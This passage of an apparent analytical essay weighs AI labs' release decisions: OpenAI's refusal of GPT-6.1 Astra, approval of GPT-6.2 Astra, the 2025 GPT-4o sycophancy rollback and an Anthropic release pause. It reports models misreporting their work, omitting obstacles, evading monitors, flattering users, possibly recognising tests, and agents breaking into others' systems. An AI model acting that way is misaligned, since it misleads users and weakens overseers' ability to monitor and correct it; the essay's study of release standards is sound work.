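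InfoCity reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the problems, train the model's base further with reinforcement learning and build new GPT-6 models from it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also describes a plan to find the cause of the regression while refining the underlying model.

How much we can rely on GPT-6.2 Astra's scores depends on how OpenAI developed it, which is unclear. If OpenAI trained it from the same base until the old faults disappeared from the tests, it was a resubmission, and passing those tests is weaker evidence than it would be for a fresh candidate. If OpenAI developed it separately, it was the next candidate in the search.

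### Whether OpenAI held its standard

At first glance, OpenAI seems to have followed the theory. The day before its developer conference, it publicly refused to release a more capable model that it had already scheduled. Seven weeks later it released a model that did better work than GPT-6 Astra and behaved about as well on most tests.

A few worse scores don't refute this account. Suppose a lab runs twelve alignment tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of showing a decline by luck. At least one test will show a decline 72 per cent of the time, and at least two will 34 per cent of the time. A lab that refused every candidate with any worse score would reject most such models. OpenAI also disclosed the declines, though it might have preferred not to.

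A less flattering account is that OpenAI only required the new model to be roughly as good as the last one, which is a weak standard if the last one wasn't good enough. On the day OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The model strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in the institute's tests, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. OpenAI's own tests had shown the opposite. How safe a model *similar to GPT-6 Astra* is therefore depends on whose tests one trusts.

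OpenAI refused GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then approved a model that failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The approved model's fault may be less serious, since leaving out a missing file is not as bad as claiming to have done something one hasn't, but both give the user a false picture of the work.

The pattern is clearer for monitoring. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI approved both. OpenAI could reply that it had added monitoring and that GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers instructed it to. But a lab that compares each model only with the previous one can approve two small declines in monitorability that add up to a large one.

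Such drift is easy to miss because detecting a small decline takes many test cases. Suppose a lab's current model breaks a restriction in 10 per cent of test cases. With 200 cases per model, the lab has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent but only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent. It would need some 3,800 cases per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller rise. So a lab that requires "no detectable decline" will usually refuse the model at 20 per cent and approve the one at 12 per cent. If it approves five releases in a row that each add two percentage points, its model will break the restriction in 20 per cent of cases, as often as the one it refused.

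Mowshowitz objects even when scores stay level. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to get harder as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and questions whether some of the better behaviour OpenAI reported for the model is a warning sign rather than good news. Test scores can't easily answer that objection, because a model that has learned to recognise tests would also score well.

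The refusal does show that OpenAI's standard could stop a launch. It is decent evidence that the company won't release a model that is clearly worse than its predecessor on a fault it cares about. It is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI would refuse a model that was slightly worse, or one that was no worse than its predecessor, however badly it misbehaved.

### The record that would settle it

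The most useful missing evidence is scores for all three models on the same tests. Two groups of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) match the reasons for the refusal. One measures whether the model obeys restrictions, including whether it respects warnings. The other measures whether it deceives users, including when its search tool is broken. If GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than GPT-6.1 on both, the wait achieved its purpose. If it did only a little better, OpenAI probably lowered its standard or put more weight on other things.

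The scores have to come from the same version of each test. By September 22, less than a week before the refusal, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and retested GPT-6 Astra on the new versions, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026). Retesting the old model was the right way to introduce the new tests, but a reader who compares a September score with a November one could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

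Outsiders would also need to see the threshold that OpenAI wrote down before testing began. A fixed limit, such as "no more than 5 per cent of cases", would support the view that the company held a standard. If the limit was GPT-6 Astra's own score plus a margin, the drift described above is a danger. The record should list every checkpoint that OpenAI tested between September 28 and November 17, including those that failed, and identify which tests the training team had seen. It should also include the reviewers' written recommendations for both candidates, because a reviewer who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra over its reporting must have had some view about the obstacles that GPT-6.2 omitted.

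Labs mostly publish safety results for the models they release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page covers how its deployed models perform, and its recent entries include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but nothing for GPT-6.1 Astra. An approved model's scores show only that the lab's standard is no higher than those scores. If labs also published the scores of models they refused to release, readers could estimate roughly where the standard is.

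### What seven weeks of waiting cost

OpenAI meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released its successor on November 17, so users waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, which is a fairly steep discount, that delay reduces the upgrade's value by 6 to 15 per cent.

In the earlier example, releasing a safe model is worth 1 and releasing an unsafe one is worth −10. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been safe, and its successor was certain to be safe and equally useful, refusing it would have lost only 0.06 to 0.15. A false release would then be about 70 to 190 times as bad as a false rejection. With five reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the quota formula gives four sign-offs anywhere in that range, compared with three if no successor were coming.

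This calculation relies on hindsight, because OpenAI could not have known in September that a successor would pass in November. But the company had reason to be optimistic. On the day of the refusal, a spokesperson said that more models would come out soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports that it did better work than GPT-6 Sol, and that it more often obeyed explicit restrictions and admitted that a search tool was broken. So a model could improve at its work without getting worse at respecting limits, and it was worth waiting for a better Astra.

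GPT-6.1 Sol also made the wait easier for users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. A lab with several models in service can be stricter about each one. The simple search model doesn't capture this because it includes only one old model to fall back on.

The delay probably hurt OpenAI more than it hurt users. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on an overall index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation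 of $1.25 trillion.

A second refusal in November would therefore have hurt OpenAI more than the first did, which gave the company a reason to accept a worse candidate. It is not publicly known whether this influenced the approval. When a lab refuses a candidate, it can guard against this suspicion by setting the standard for the next one that same day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made the opposite choice a year and a half earlier. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

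According to OpenAI, the automated tests looked good, and so did an experiment in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

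The good numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a new signal that it believes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model could pass that test at least as easily as a good one.

Invented numbers can show why the testers' doubts could deserve more weight than users' approval. Suppose one update in ten behaves badly, and users like 90 per cent of both good and bad updates. An update that users like then still has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. If testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of bad updates and 20 per cent of good ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 25 per cent chance of being bad. The lab should then launch it only if a bad launch is at most three times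 as harmful as a needless refusal. A short delay for another test would have been less harmful than either mistake, since the old version was working.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (making up facts) as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user experiments looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and let some users volunteer to try models early. It would announce even subtle updates and describe known limitations.

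The changes gave the testers' concerns more influence but, as far as the account shows, didn't give any tester a veto. They also fit what happened in 2026, when OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, although it was more capable. The 2025 promises may not have caused that refusal, because by then OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems and the company was under pressure to show restraint.

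The outcome in 2025 depended on OpenAI being able to undo the release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* notes that OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic updates. Users were therefore exposed for only a few days, although someone who made an impulsive decision in that time could not necessarily reverse it.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

A lab can also decide to wait without rejecting any particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company would also start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, to leave time for security and alignment work.

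Under the pause, the safeguards must meet a condition before any general release, however good the next checkpoint is. This makes sense if the same weakness would affect every candidate, because each review would end in the same refusal. Anthropic can keep finished models and choose among them later. Restricted release still seems possible, since the pause covers only general release. The company has previously offered a model only to approved organisations, and ITPro gives Claude Mythos as an example.

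Anthropic was well placed to wait because Claude Fable 5.2, which was already out, scored 65 on the index that Mynavi News cites, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. A company whose current product leads loses little in the first weeks of a pause. If rivals overtake Anthropic, it will lose more by waiting and will be more tempted to declare the filters good enough.

"Until the filters improve" is a hard condition to check, because almost any change is an improvement. Bostrom credits Binder with a rule that can provide a stopping point, which is to wait as long as the chance of success rises faster than delay reduces the value of success. Suppose the filters have an 80 per cent chance of preventing serious misuse, and each month of work halves the remaining risk. If a failure would only lose the benefits, then at a monthly discount factor of 0.95 the lab should wait two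 months and release when the chance reaches 95 per cent. If a failure would do ten times as much harm as a success does good, the lab should wait five months, until the chance reaches 99.4 per cent.

These numbers are made up, but the comparison shows why a lab should publish the level of protection it is waiting for. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it ended the pause because the filters reached that level or because a competitor released something better.

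### Quotas, defaults and deadlines in the five decisions

| Decision | Quota | Default | Deadline pressure | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update: approved, then withdrawn | Not public | Earlier version stays | Not public | Probably low, since the earlier version worked |
| GPT-6 Astra: approved | Formally 1 of 1; actual votes not public | Older models stay | Not public | Not public |
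| GPT-6.1 Astra: refused | Formally 1 of 1; actual votes not public | GPT-6 Astra stays | October target | 17 to 47 days without an upgrade |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: approved | Formally 1 of 1; actual votes not public | GPT-6 Astra stays | Stronger rivals, funding round; any fixed date not public | Length of a further wait not public |
| Anthropic: general release paused | Approvals needed to end it not public | No general release | No announced end date | Grows if rivals overtake; size not public |

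In all five cases, the lab could fall back on a working model if it released nothing new. In the theory, that fallback is the safer default, and it probably made refusing GPT-6.1 Astra easier. OpenAI let its target month pass, but a lab that had promised customers a model by a certain day might have found reasons to release it.

The quota column is the least informative, so these cases cannot show whether requiring three or four sign-offs works better than requiring one. If five people reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra and all of them objected, OpenAI faced an easy decision. The process was very different if four approved and Sam Altman alone refused, or if everyone objected except the person with the final say, but the announcement would be the same in all three cases.
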